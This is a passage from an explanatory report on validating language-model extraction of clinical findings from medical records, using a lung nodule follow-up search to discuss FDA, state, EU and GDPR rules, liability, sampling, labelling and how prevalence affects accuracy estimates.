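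The FDA is also considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes patient-facing software less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance and invites comments until 19 October 2026, so none of this is binding yet. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so hospitals have no approved product to compare theirs with.

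### The federal rule on discrimination

Section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations prohibits health care providers that receive federal funds from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of *patient care decision support tools*. The term covers any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. Since 1 May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

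The Department of Health and Human Services excluded tools for purely administrative tasks, such as patient scheduling, when it issued the rule. The lung nodule search affects who gets medical follow-up, so the hospital should assume that the rule applies. The duty to identify tools can easily cover language models. For example, the Mount Sinai software described earlier passed the patient's age and sex to the model with every piece of text. Clinical notes often mention these characteristics even when the software doesn't pass them separately.

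The rule does not require a person to review each finding, and reviewing flagged records wouldn't necessarily reveal discrimination. Suppose the model misses overdue patients more often when their notes record conversations through an interpreter. A reviewer who sees only flagged records may find all of them correct. The hospital has to compare missed cases between groups to detect the difference. The rule doesn't prescribe a method or define what counts as a reasonable effort.

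### State laws on reviewing AI output

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to include a disclaimer when generative AI writes a message to a patient about their clinical information, and to explain how the patient can contact a person. In a letter or email, the disclaimer must appear at the beginning.

The message doesn't need the disclaimer or the instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it (*State Member Board Briefs*, 2025). The law has applied since 1 January 2025, and the Medical Board of California (2026) has posted information about it for physicians. The board can discipline physicians who break the law, while facilities and clinics answer to their own licensing authorities.

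The exemption depends on who reviews the message. A hospital can omit the disclaimer from an AI-written letter about an overdue nodule scan if a nurse approves the letter, but not if an unlicensed clerk does. According to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*, scheduling and billing messages fall outside the law. A message that only confirms an appointment therefore needs no disclaimer, but one that mentions a nodule probably does because it concerns the patient's health.

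AB 3030 doesn't expressly require the provider to compare the message with the medical record. A nurse could approve a clear, polite letter to the wrong patient, and the letter would still seem to qualify for the exemption from California's disclaimer requirement. The law also seems not to apply if staff wrote the letter and a model only chose who should receive it. A hospital that wants to prevent false positives therefore needs a stricter review than the exemption requires.

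Texas comes closer to requiring a review of the model's output. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's medical record. Practitioners must act within their licence or other authorisation, review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients that they use AI. These duties took effect on 1 September 2025.

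It isn't clear how much of the lung nodule search this covers. A radiologist has already described the nodule and recommended a scan, so using a model to find that recommendation may not count as a diagnostic use. But if the model recommends what to do next, its output looks more like a recommendation on a course of treatment. A finding that the software writes into the patient's chart is probably a record created with AI, but a temporary list on a nurse's screen may not be. When the model reports nothing, there may be no record to review.

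The version of the bill first introduced in the Texas Legislature would have required practitioners to review all information obtained through the AI process to ensure its accuracy. The enacted law does not go that far and refers instead to records created with AI and to the Medical Board's standards. A hospital that wants to be safe could still check the accuracy of every finding it acts on, as the original bill would have required.

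A Texas court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and up to $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one. The law doesn't specify whether each unreviewed finding counts as a separate violation. If a court counted them that way, a hospital that negligently left all 1,850 flagged findings unreviewed could face a penalty of up to $9.25 million. After three violations, a regulatory agency can also take disciplinary action, which may include suspending or revoking a licence.

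S.B. 1188 also requires decision tools built into electronic health records to include the patient's biological sex if the tools assist with treatment decisions. The federal rule on discrimination permits this, but lists sex among the inputs that a provider must look for and consider. A Texas hospital may therefore have to include the patient's sex and then make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination in how the tool uses it.

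TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law* describes two 2025 Texas laws, including S.B. 1188, that require physicians to disclose AI use. A Texas hospital therefore has to check both, even if a practitioner reviews every record. California's AB 1979, a bill from the 2025–26 session, concerns clinical decision support and professional judgment. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it would still allow AI in communication that requires no professional judgment, such as automated messages about updates to a patient's record. California hospitals should check whether the bill became law, and in what form, before they let unlicensed staff act on a model's output.

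### The European Union's rules on oversight and automated decisions

The EU's AI Act imposes its main human oversight duties on high-risk systems. A system that reads medical records can be high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, and an independent body must assess it before its maker can sell it. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally needs such an assessment. A tool that selects patients for nodule follow-up may well be high-risk, but one that only fills a research database usually won't be.

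Unlike US law, the EU regulation has no exemption for software whose recommendations a professional can independently review. The same lung nodule search could therefore fall outside device regulation in the US but be a high-risk system in the EU. European guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or performs simple searches of data, but a model that interprets whether a recommendation still applies probably does more than a simple search.

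A tool can also be high-risk because of its use. The Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care, and systems for triaging emergency patients. Reminding patients of a scan that a doctor already recommended doesn't clearly fit either category. Using a model to decide who qualifies for genetic testing at a public hospital would be closer to the first.

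Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that makes the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. These people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system works.

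Neither article requires the overseer to hold a clinical licence or check every finding. A trained abstractor could therefore oversee the search if they were competent and had the authority to reject the model's findings. A clerk whose manager expects them to approve everything would lack the authority that Article 26 requires, even if they spotted the errors. National professional law may still reserve diagnosis or treatment decisions for clinicians.

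The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation already applies. Hospitals buying a system for several years should ask now how the vendor plans to meet the later duties, since adding proper evidence screens and controls afterwards could be expensive.

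Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but for health data they generally require suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

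A reminder about a scan probably doesn't affect someone significantly enough to fall under Article 22, but an automatic change to their medication almost certainly would. The effect on patients the model doesn't flag is harder to judge. If the model's search were the only way to get follow-up, leaving someone out could seriously affect them without any person having considered their case. A hospital could reduce this risk by keeping the usual follow-up through the referring doctor.

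A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs off on it. European data protection authorities expect meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By analogy, a model's finding might count as the decision if reviewers nearly always approved it without looking at the record.

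### What professional bodies recommend

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, companies and researchers. It recommends that hospitals set up governance, test tools locally, monitor their quality and risks, train staff and report safety events. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't call for human review of every finding. The monitoring it recommends addresses a weakness of the rules on individual review, since a nurse checking one record can't see that errors are becoming more common across thousands of records.

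The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI in health says that people should remain in control of medical decisions. Its later guidance on large multimodal models, which can process text, images and other data, also warns of automation bias. Neither is legally binding. Both support keeping a clinician in charge of treatment, but a hospital can't use them to work out how many findings a person should check.

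US medical boards focus on the individual physician. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) cites April 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards. The federation considers physicians responsible for how they use AI and respond to its recommendations, and expects them to be able to explain their decisions. Saying that a model flagged a finding would be a poor explanation for changing a drug, especially if the prescriber could have opened the source note. The guidance is advisory, but individual boards can use it when judging a physician's conduct.

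### Who is responsible for a wrong or missed finding

None of these rules fully settles who must compensate a patient for harm. In US malpractice law, the patient generally has to show that a clinician or hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A prescriber who changes a drug because of a false finding may therefore be liable even if software produced the finding. They may have a better defence if they checked the original report and any later results, because a reviewer can take reasonable care and still make a mistake.

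The hospital can also be responsible, both as the reviewer's employer and for how it organised the work. If it gives nurses ten seconds per record, shows them only a source quote, and then blames them for missing a later scan, a patient could argue that the process made careful review impossible. Studies of whether reviewers catch errors, covered in a later section, would be relevant evidence.

Flagged records that nobody reviews create a different risk. Before the search, the hospital may not have known which patients were overdue. Afterwards, it has a list of 1,850 names, and a patient who later develops advanced cancer could ask why nobody acted on the list. The hospital should arrange enough staff time for the reviews before running the search, or start with a smaller batch of records.

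It may be harder to show that the search harmed the 100 missed patients, because the hospital would also have missed them without it. That argument is much weaker if staff stopped their usual checks after the hospital introduced the model. The ordering clinician remains responsible for follow-up either way, so the hospital should tell clinicians that an unflagged record does not prove that follow-up is complete.

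The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for patients to claim against the makers of defective software. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient won't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, but will still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The hospital can still be liable under national negligence law if the extracted findings were poorly reviewed.

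A hospital may later have to prove what its reviewer did, so it should record who reviewed each finding and when, which model version produced it, what evidence the reviewer saw, and what they decided. A status of "reviewed" alone doesn't show whether the reviewer opened the patient's record or just clicked a button.

### The rules side by side

| Rule and who it binds | Reviewer | Act required | Status |
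|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support (software makers) | Licensed, registered or certified health care professional | Make independent review of each recommendation's basis possible | Statute in force; current guidance from January 2026, not binding |
| 45 CFR 92.210 (providers receiving federal funds) | Not specified | Look for tools that use protected characteristics and reduce the risk of discrimination | In force; these duties apply since 1 May 2025 |
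| California AB 3030 (facilities, clinics and physicians' offices) | Licensed or certified provider, if the hospital wants the exemption | Read and review the AI-written message, or include a disclaimer and contact instructions | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| Texas S.B. 1188 (health care practitioners using AI for diagnosis) | The practitioner | Review records created with AI and disclose its use to patients | In force since 1 September 2025 |
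| EU AI Act, Article 14 (providers of high-risk systems) | People assigned to oversight | Design the system so that they can understand, override and stop it | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (hospitals using high-risk systems) | Competent, trained people with authority and support | Assign them to oversight and monitor the system | Same dates as Article 14 |
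| GDPR, Article 22 (organisations deciding about people) | Someone with authority and competence to change the decision | Avoid solely automated decisions with significant effects, unless an exception applies | In force since 25 May 2018 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI (health care organisations) | Not specified for each finding | Test tools locally, monitor them and train staff | Voluntary, published September 2025 |
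| World Health Organization (governments, developers and providers) | Clinicians and other responsible people | Keep people in control of medical decisions | Advisory, first published 2021 |
| Federation of State Medical Boards (physicians) | The physician | Take responsibility for decisions made with AI and be able to explain them | Advisory, published April 2024 |

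## Measuring the model's errors on local records

The calculations for the lung nodule search assumed that the model flags 90% of overdue patients and leaves 95% of the others unflagged. A real hospital has to measure these rates by comparing the model's answers with those of people who have read the same records. It can't rely on figures from a vendor or a published study, because accuracy varies too much from one question to the next. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the questions of a heart registry. The models were right every time on some questions and 12% of the time on the worst.

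### Defining the finding

The hospital should first write down what counts as the finding, in enough detail that two people reading the same record would give the same answer. "Overdue for nodule follow-up" is ambiguous in many cases. If a report recommends a scan "in 6 to 12 months", the patient could become overdue after six months or after twelve. A PET scan may or may not count as the recommended CT. The people who label the records and the model should get the same rules for these cases, or the hospital will count differences in definition as model errors.

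In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search hospital admission notes for patients who had lived in a nursing home or similar facility in the previous year, because such patients often carry resistant bacteria. The human readers followed guidelines that a group of experts had agreed on, while the model got a short definition. In 1,017 notes from the University of Maryland's hospitals, the model missed 2 of 76 residents and wrongly flagged 21 other patients. Six of those 21 lived in retirement or independent-living communities. In three cases the note only recommended a future move to a facility, in another three the patient needed help with daily activities but the note mentioned no facility, and two patients had stayed in addiction treatment or recovery homes. Many of these wrongly flagged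 patients were borderline cases under the definition, and better instructions might prevent such errors. The model missed the two residents because one note used an acronym for the facility and the other used an informal name.

The team added the disputed cases to the instructions and ran the model again on 1,067 notes from Johns Hopkins Hospital. Specificity there rose from 93% to 96%, and sensitivity fell from 96% to 94%, a difference of one patient. The Hopkins notes were a fair test because the team had revised the instructions using only Maryland notes. A hospital should also set some records aside for the final test, since instructions usually perform better on the records used to revise them than on new ones.

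### Drawing the sample

The sample should be a random selection of the records the hospital will search. A random 1,000 of the 20,000 chest CT reports would include about 950 patients who are not overdue, enough to estimate specificity to within about 1.5 percentage points. But it would include only about 50 overdue patients. If the model flagged 45 of them, the estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample) of 78% to 97%. Halving that range would take about four times as many records.

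This takes a lot of time. Goodman's readers took 2.5 minutes per note, so two people each reading 1,000 notes at that speed would need more than 80 hours in total, and the nodule search also requires them to read later records. The hospital can use this time better by sampling in waves, as *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) describes for health record data in general. That team first sampled conservatively because it knew nothing about the quality of its data, then used the results to choose a more targeted second sample. The early checks also exposed a fault in the extraction software, which had been written as if every patient visit included vital signs. With a first wave of 100 records, a hospital could find such a fault before labelling the other 900.

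A random sample will include too few patients from some groups to estimate a miss rate for them. If one patient in ten needs an interpreter, for example, 1,000 reports will include only about five overdue patients who need one. The hospital therefore has to sample more records from these groups and correct for the oversampling when it calculates the overall figures.

The results should include records that the software fails to process. In Maryland, a safety filter blocked 3 of the 1,020 notes because they mentioned violence or self-harm. The same three notes failed in every repeat run, so running the search again would not have helped. The team left them out of its scores, but in an outreach program the search would miss these patients without anyone noticing, so the hospital should count them as unflagged.

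### Labelling the records

Two people should label each record independently and without seeing the model's answer, because automation bias would shift their labels towards that answer. They then settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third person to decide. Matheson and colleagues did this for every question in their registry study, and their two certified abstractors agreed on about 98% of the answers before any discussion.

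Other teams economised here. In *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records*, five oncologists labelled 366 of 7,756 breast cancer patients, and a senior colleague checked 37 of the 366. At Maryland, two readers both labelled 50 notes and then divided the rest, because their agreement on the 50 was high. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

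kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Their kappa was 0.85, which most researchers would consider very good. But only about 7% of the patients were residents, so 50 notes would contain three or four of them. If one reader found four residents and the other found only three of them, they would agree on 98% of the notes. Chance agreement would be 87%, so kappa would be 0.85 even though the second reader had missed a quarter of the residents. For a rare finding, the hospital should look at how many of the positive records both readers found, and it needs more than 50 records for this.

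Another model can do the labelling. *VISTA Architect* (2026) describes a system that extracted 15 items for each of 1,180 patients with chest tumours. GPT-5 graded all 17,700 answers, and clinicians checked its grading for 30 patients. The scores were high, for example 99.1% correct for radiation therapy and 94.8% for allergies. But GPT-5 had also helped produce the answers, so it may have marked as correct the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, and 30 patients is a small sample for ruling this out.

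### Scoring by field and sorting the errors

"Overdue" combines four facts, from the recommendation to the absence of a documented reason to skip the scan, and the hospital should score each one separately. If the model gets each fact right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right for only 81% of patients. A single overall score would not show which facts the model gets wrong.

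Models often extract dates less accurately than other items. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a model extracted 60 items from cancer records. Most items were more than 90% accurate, but exact-match accuracy for dates ranged from 40% to 95%. Counting dates as correct if they were off by no more than a month raised accuracy by as much as 45 percentage points. An error of that size would do little harm if a nodule scan was due a year ago, but it could change whether a scan due last week is counted as overdue. The hospital should choose the tolerance before it sees the scores.

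The hospital also needs a rule for scoring blank fields. The breast cancer team counted a match when both the model and the oncologist found nothing, and a mismatch when only one of them did. That rule is reasonable, but when a field is usually empty, the match rate is as misleading as overall accuracy was for the nodule search. For those fields, the hospital should also calculate sensitivity.

*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to sort the results. It compares up to 61 items per patient, extracted from German notes about prostate cancer radiotherapy, with entries that study staff had made in a research database. The table gives the results for the ten test patients.

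| Staff entry | Model's answer | Share of values | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | The same value | 79.0% | |
| "Unknown" | "Unknown" | 4.8% | |
| "Unknown" | A value | 3.0% | Staff missed it, or the model invented it |
| Blank | A value | 2.5% | Staff did not enter it, or the model invented it |
| A value | "Unknown" | 2.0% | The model missed it |
| A value | A different value | 8.6% | Either may be wrong, or the notes conflict |

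Someone then has to read the records behind each kind of mismatch and note the cause, because the remedy depends on it. If the definition is unclear, the hospital can rewrite it. If the model never received the relevant document, a better prompt won't help. If the notes contradict each other, the hospital may have to send such cases to a person.

### What published studies found

Hart and Bergamaschi scored their seven models on real breast cancer reports against 6,651 expert-annotated values. The best model extracted 87.7% correctly and the worst 61.8%. The experts annotated only what was present in the reports, so the team couldn't count values that a model supplied for absent fields. The study therefore gives no false positive rate for real reports.

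The paper compares these results with overall accuracy on artificial test cases, almost half of which contained no value to find. Sensitivity on the artificial cases is a fairer comparison. It was 97.8% for the best model and 90.2% for the worst, so performance fell by 10 and 28 percentage points on real reports, slightly less than the paper's figures of 11 and 32. A hospital that had tested only on artificial cases would still have greatly overestimated how well the models perform on real reports.

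In the registry study, the models answered 232 questions about 25 patients who had undergone heart catheter procedures. Before seeing any of the models' output, the abstractors sorted the questions by how much judgment they required. The table covers the 157 questions that applied to at least 20 patients.

| Type of question | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient received a drug or had an event | 62 | 96.1% |
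| Whether a condition is present | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory values and measurements | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% |
| Time of an event | 4 | 62.0% |

Accuracy was 100% for diabetes and high blood pressure, but 20% for the date and time of arrival and 12% for the reason for the procedure. The team told the models to decline to answer when unsure, but the models declined only 1% of the time overall and 4.9% on the timing questions. A hospital therefore can't rely on a model to flag the cases it is likely to get wrong.

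The figures are uncertain because the study had only 25 patients. Even if the model answered a question correctly for all 25, its true error rate on that question could be as high as 14%. The bottom row of the table is an average of four questions. Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, which sells abstraction services, and the other two advise it. But the result is not very favorable to the technology, and the order of the categories is plausible.

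*Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (Zhong, Porto and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,416 reports of procedures to remove clots from the brain's arteries. The best model agreed with the labels of trained hospital staff 94.8% of the time across eight items. Agreement was 99.1% on whether the doctor had placed a stent in the neck artery and 87.3% on the score for the severity of the stroke. The comparison between models left out any item for which the best model had given no valid answer or the staff had entered no label. The team excluded these items because staff could use tables that the models never saw, so some answers were not in the reports. This exclusion also removes cases in which the best model overlooked something that was in the report, and those errors matter most in a search for overdue patients.

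### Why the results differ so much

In the stroke study, each answer came from one report in a standard format. The registry questions drew on whole records, where the same fact can appear in many places. In a pilot with three patients, the model identified an average of 89 possible sources per question about a patient's history, and it could answer from fewer than half of them. For the main study, abstractors chose which documents the model would see for each kind of question. A hospital that gives a model the entire record might get worse results.

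Contradictions and missing information seem to cause more errors than untidy writing. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* describes a test on 40 artificial doctors' letters with deliberately introduced flaws. Spelling mistakes did not affect accuracy, but contradictions and especially missing information reduced it substantially. In a separate set of letters without these flaws, the model extracted 99.7% of the items correctly.

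The type of question also matters. A model can often copy the name of a drug from one sentence, but to establish when a patient arrived it may have to choose between the times recorded by the ambulance crew, the triage nurse and the billing office. These explanations don't account for the models' poor results on the breast cancer reports, which were single documents with a standard structure. There, the models had to choose among 229 possible fields and match the expert's value exactly, which is much harder than answering one yes-or-no question about a note.

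In the nodule search, the hospital should expect more errors in determining whether a patient has had a recommended follow-up scan than in determining whether the CT report recommended one. The recommendation is usually explicit, but checking for the later scan depends on dates and documents from several places, so the hospital should use more records to validate that part. A newer model may do better than those in these studies, but the hospital should still test it on local records and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

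### Errors in the reference standard

All these scores treat the human answers as correct. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, combined studies published between 1978 and 2008 and found that people abstracting medical records got 6.57% of values wrong on average, with rates ranging from under 1% to almost 28%. Training and continuous checking help. With both, *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* reports an error rate of 1.04% across all fields, or 2.57% across only the fields with an entry.

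Labels from a hospital's routine work may be worse than labels made for the purpose. A medical physicist checked the routine entries for the ten test patients in the radiotherapy study and found that about 7.5% needed correction. Among the 90 patients whose records the team had used to develop the prompt, staff had left the date of one fitness score blank 24 times, although the date was in the notes in 23 of those cases. The automatic comparison counted all of these as mismatches. But the model's date was correct in only 14 of the 24 cases, according to Nachbar and colleagues' table.

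At Johns Hopkins, where one person had read each note, the model's second run produced 41 apparent false positives and 3 apparent misses. The team reread these 44 notes and decided that the human reader had been wrong in 35 of the 41 and in 2 of the 3. If these corrections are right, the positive predictive value was 93%, not 52%, and the readers had overlooked 35 of at least 81 residents. Goodman and colleagues did not adjust their published scores because they had not reread the 978 notes that both the reader and the model had labelled negative. Some of those notes may describe residents whom both overlooked.

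The effect on the score depends on which errors people make. The next table applies three kinds of human error to the nodule search.

| Error in the reference standard | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 49% |
| People miss 10% of overdue patients, independently of the model | 90% | 44% |
| People wrongly label 1% of the other patients as overdue | 76% | 49% |
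| People miss 50 of the 100 patients whom the model also misses | 95% | 49% |

In the second row, the model correctly flags 90 of the 100 patients whom people missed, and each counts as a false positive. In the third row, people wrongly add about 190 patients to the 1,000 who are truly overdue. The model correctly leaves about 180 of those 190 unflagged, and each counts as a false negative. A tiny error rate distorts the results this much because so few patients are overdue. The last row is the most dangerous for patients because errors shared by the person and the model make the model look better than it is. Shared errors are likely when a note is ambiguous or a scan from another hospital is missing from the record, since the person and the model then have the same misleading information.

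Many teams reread only the records on which the model and the first reader disagreed. This can't reveal errors that both made, so the corrected score will usually be too high. The hospital should include a random sample of agreements in the second reading and hide which answer came from the model.

Disagreements can still show whether the person or the model is more accurate, because where the two agree they are both right or both wrong. Zhong's team had two senior stroke physicians and four medical students judge 20 random disagreements for each of the eight items. The panel sided with the model in all 20 disagreements about clot-dissolving treatment. It sided with the staff in 19 and the model in 1 of those about widening an artery inside the skull with a balloon, perhaps because doctors describe that procedure in many different ways. Replacing the staff with the model would have made the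 first item more accurate in these reports and the second less accurate.

### How prevalence changes the result

If only 1% of patients are overdue instead of 5%, the model's positive predictive value falls from 49% to 15%, as the second year of the nodule search showed. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds that a flag is correct = odds that a patient is overdue × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

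With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the last fraction is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so a flag always multiplies the odds by 18. The odds after a flag therefore depend on the odds before the search.

| Prevalence | Odds before the search | Odds after a flag | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 18 to 99 | 15% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 18 to 19 | 49% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 18 to 4 | 82% |
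| 50% | 1 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% |

Developers often test on a set in which half the records contain the finding, because they can then collect enough positive records without reading many others. A vendor could truthfully report that 95% of the model's flags were correct on such a set, while only 15% or 49% are correct at the hospital, depending on how common the finding is in its records. The hospital should ask the vendor for the sensitivity, the specificity and the share of positive records in the test set. If 1% of the hospital's records contain the finding, the model would need a specificity of about 99% for 49% of its flags to be correct.

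Sensitivity and specificity can also change from place to place. With the original instructions, 78% of the flags for long-term care were correct in Maryland and 40% at Johns Hopkins. The lower prevalence at Hopkins (4.5%, compared with 7.5% in Maryland) would by itself have lowered the figure from 78% to about 67%. The rest of the drop came from the lower specificity at Hopkins, where all the patients had been in intensive care. Errors by the human readers presumably explain part of that lower specificity.

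### Audits that oversample flagged records

Random sampling yields few overdue patients, so many teams check a larger share of the flagged records than of the unflagged ones. This is sensible, but simply adding up the results gives the wrong sensitivity. Suppose the hospital checks 300 of its 1,850 flagged records and 700 of its 18,150 unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the group | 1,850 | 18,150 |
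| Records checked | 300 | 700 |
| Overdue patients among those checked | 146 | 4 |
| Estimated overdue patients in the whole group | 900 | 104 |

The checked records include 150 overdue patients, of whom the model flagged 146, which suggests a sensitivity of 97%. But each checked flagged record stands for about 6 records, while each checked unflagged record stands for about 26. The hospital has to multiply the share of overdue patients in each group by the size of that group before it combines them:

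sensitivity = (flagged records × share overdue) / (flagged records × share overdue + unflagged records × share overdue).

This gives a sensitivity of 900 / 1,004, or 90%. Because the estimate of missed patients is based on four people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 97%, no narrower than with a simple random sample of 1,000. Checking more flagged records would improve the estimate of the positive predictive value, but a more precise estimate of sensitivity requires checking more unflagged records.

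Vishwanathan, Wasserthal and colleagues (2026), in *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, report an audit that needs this correction. To establish the normal size of the brain's fluid-filled spaces, they used a model to search clinical summaries for dementia and other brain disease, and excluded the patients who had it. A short question first reduced 210,761 summaries to 17,932, and a more detailed prompt then flagged 7,037 of those. A radiology resident checked 100 summaries.

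| Result of the search | Summaries | Checked | Relevant disease found by the resident | Estimated total with relevant disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative at the first step | 192,829 | 25 | 2 | 15,426 |
| Negative at the second step | 10,895 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive at the second step | 7,037 | 50 | 43 | 6,052 |

The paper reports a sensitivity of 0.96, based on the raw counts (43/45). However, the two misses come from a group of almost 193,000 summaries, in which each checked summary represents about 7,700. Weighting for this lowers the estimated sensitivity to 28% (6,052/21,478).

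That figure is extremely uncertain. With 2 misses among 25 summaries, the true share of misses in the group could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%, which puts the sensitivity between 11% and 76%. The range is actually somewhat wider, because this calculation treats the results for the other two groups as exact. If the resident had judged one of the two summaries differently, the estimate would be 44%. The audit therefore can't establish how good the search was, but it doesn't support 96% either. Checking 500 summaries from the first group and finding misses in the same 8% would have narrowed the range to roughly 23% to 35%.

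These figures count summaries, and the search may have missed far fewer patients. Each CT examination came with about 42 summaries on average, and the team excluded a patient if any of them was positive. If the model overlooked a patient's dementia in one summary, the team could still exclude that patient because of another. To estimate the share of patients missed, the team would have had to sample patients and read all their summaries. A hospital should sample the unit it will act on, which in the nodule search is the patient.

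The same paper also has a check that needs no weighting, because the team drew 471 radiology reports at random from those the model had screened. Accuracy for tumours and other masses was 97%, but the model missed 4 (18%) of the 22 reports that described one. Vishwanathan and colleagues present this as a low rate of 0.85%, which is the share of all 471 reports, most of which described no mass.

### Errors that field scores don't reveal

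A model can score well on every field and still produce a data set that is unfit for use. Flatiron Health, a company that supplies cancer data to researchers, developed the VALID framework to detect this. Estevez, Singh and colleagues describe its three parts in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (2025): scoring each field against expert abstraction, running automatic checks for contradictory or implausible values, and testing whether the extracted data reproduce results from human-made data or other sources. They also calculate the scores separately for different groups of patients. A journal published the framework in March 2026, according to Flatiron Health's *Ensuring reliability of curated EHR-derived data* (2026).

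*Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* (Cohen, 2025) explains why the company added the other two parts. A date that is wrong by a few days may barely affect a field's score, but it can make a treatment seem to start before the diagnosis. A model may also perform well across all oral cancer drugs combined but badly on the one drug a study is about. Cohen works for Flatiron, which has a commercial interest in customers trusting extracted data, but both problems are real and easy to check for.

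The framework can also show how reliable the human reference is. In one use, reported by Medical Economics (2025), the company compared the model with each of two abstractors who did the same work. If two experts agree on only 90% of dates, a model that agrees with one of them on 88% is doing about as well as anyone could. In the heart registry, the abstractors agreed on 98% of the answers and the models matched them on about 90%, so model errors probably account for most of the disagreement between the models and the abstractors.

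For the nodule search, automatic checks could look for due dates that fall before the CT scan, follow-up scans dated before the recommendation, and patients who have died. These checks cost almost nothing to run and can cover all 20,000 records, including the unflagged ones. The hospital could also compare the model's totals with the totals it expects. About a fifth of radiology reports recommend follow-up, so if the model found recommendations in only 2% of the chest CT reports, it would probably be missing most of them. A plausible total is weaker evidence that the model is accurate, because false findings and missed ones can cancel out. If the model wrongly listed 100 patients and missed 100 others, the total would be correct despite 200 errors.

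## Dividing the work between model and reviewers

A hospital that has measured the model's errors can decide which ones reviewers should look for. In the nodule search, each patient's record goes through eight steps. Staff select the notes, the model extracts values with their source quotes, and software merges conflicting values, checks them against rules and routes some records to a reviewer. The reviewer corrects the values, someone settles any disputes, and the system stores who decided what. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to fix later because reviewers rarely see a note that never reached the model or a value the software discarded.

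### From notes to proposed values

The nodule search needs the CT report that recommended another scan, all later chest imaging reports, and any letters or clinic notes that might explain why the patient didn't have the scan. Leaving out the original CT report makes the search miss the patient, while leaving out the follow-up scan report makes the model flag someone who isn't overdue.

Sending the model every note causes other problems. Sivaraman and colleagues built an extraction tool called Libretto with their cancer research teams, and found that irrelevant notes slowed the model and sometimes led it to return spurious values. But choosing the right notes took clinicians and data scientists hours of discussion. Some clinicians preferred to process more notes and rank the results by how much they trusted each type of note. One would take a date of diagnosis only from pathology or surgery,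 because the date in clinic notes isn't always correct. The hospital could similarly accept a radiology report as proof that a scan took place, and treat a mention of the scan in a clinic letter only as a reason to look for the report.

The model needs a way to indicate that the text doesn't contain the value it was asked to extract. Libretto splits long notes into pieces, and at first the model often answered "no" for pieces that had nothing to do with the question. The team solved this by telling the model to return nothing for those pieces. *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* tested how well models extract the size of the largest lung nodule from a report. GPT-5-mini was right 99.7% of the time and o1-mini 97.3%, but o1-mini and a Llama model did significantly worse when the report gave no size. The software should also check that each source quote appears in the note,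 which takes almost no time.

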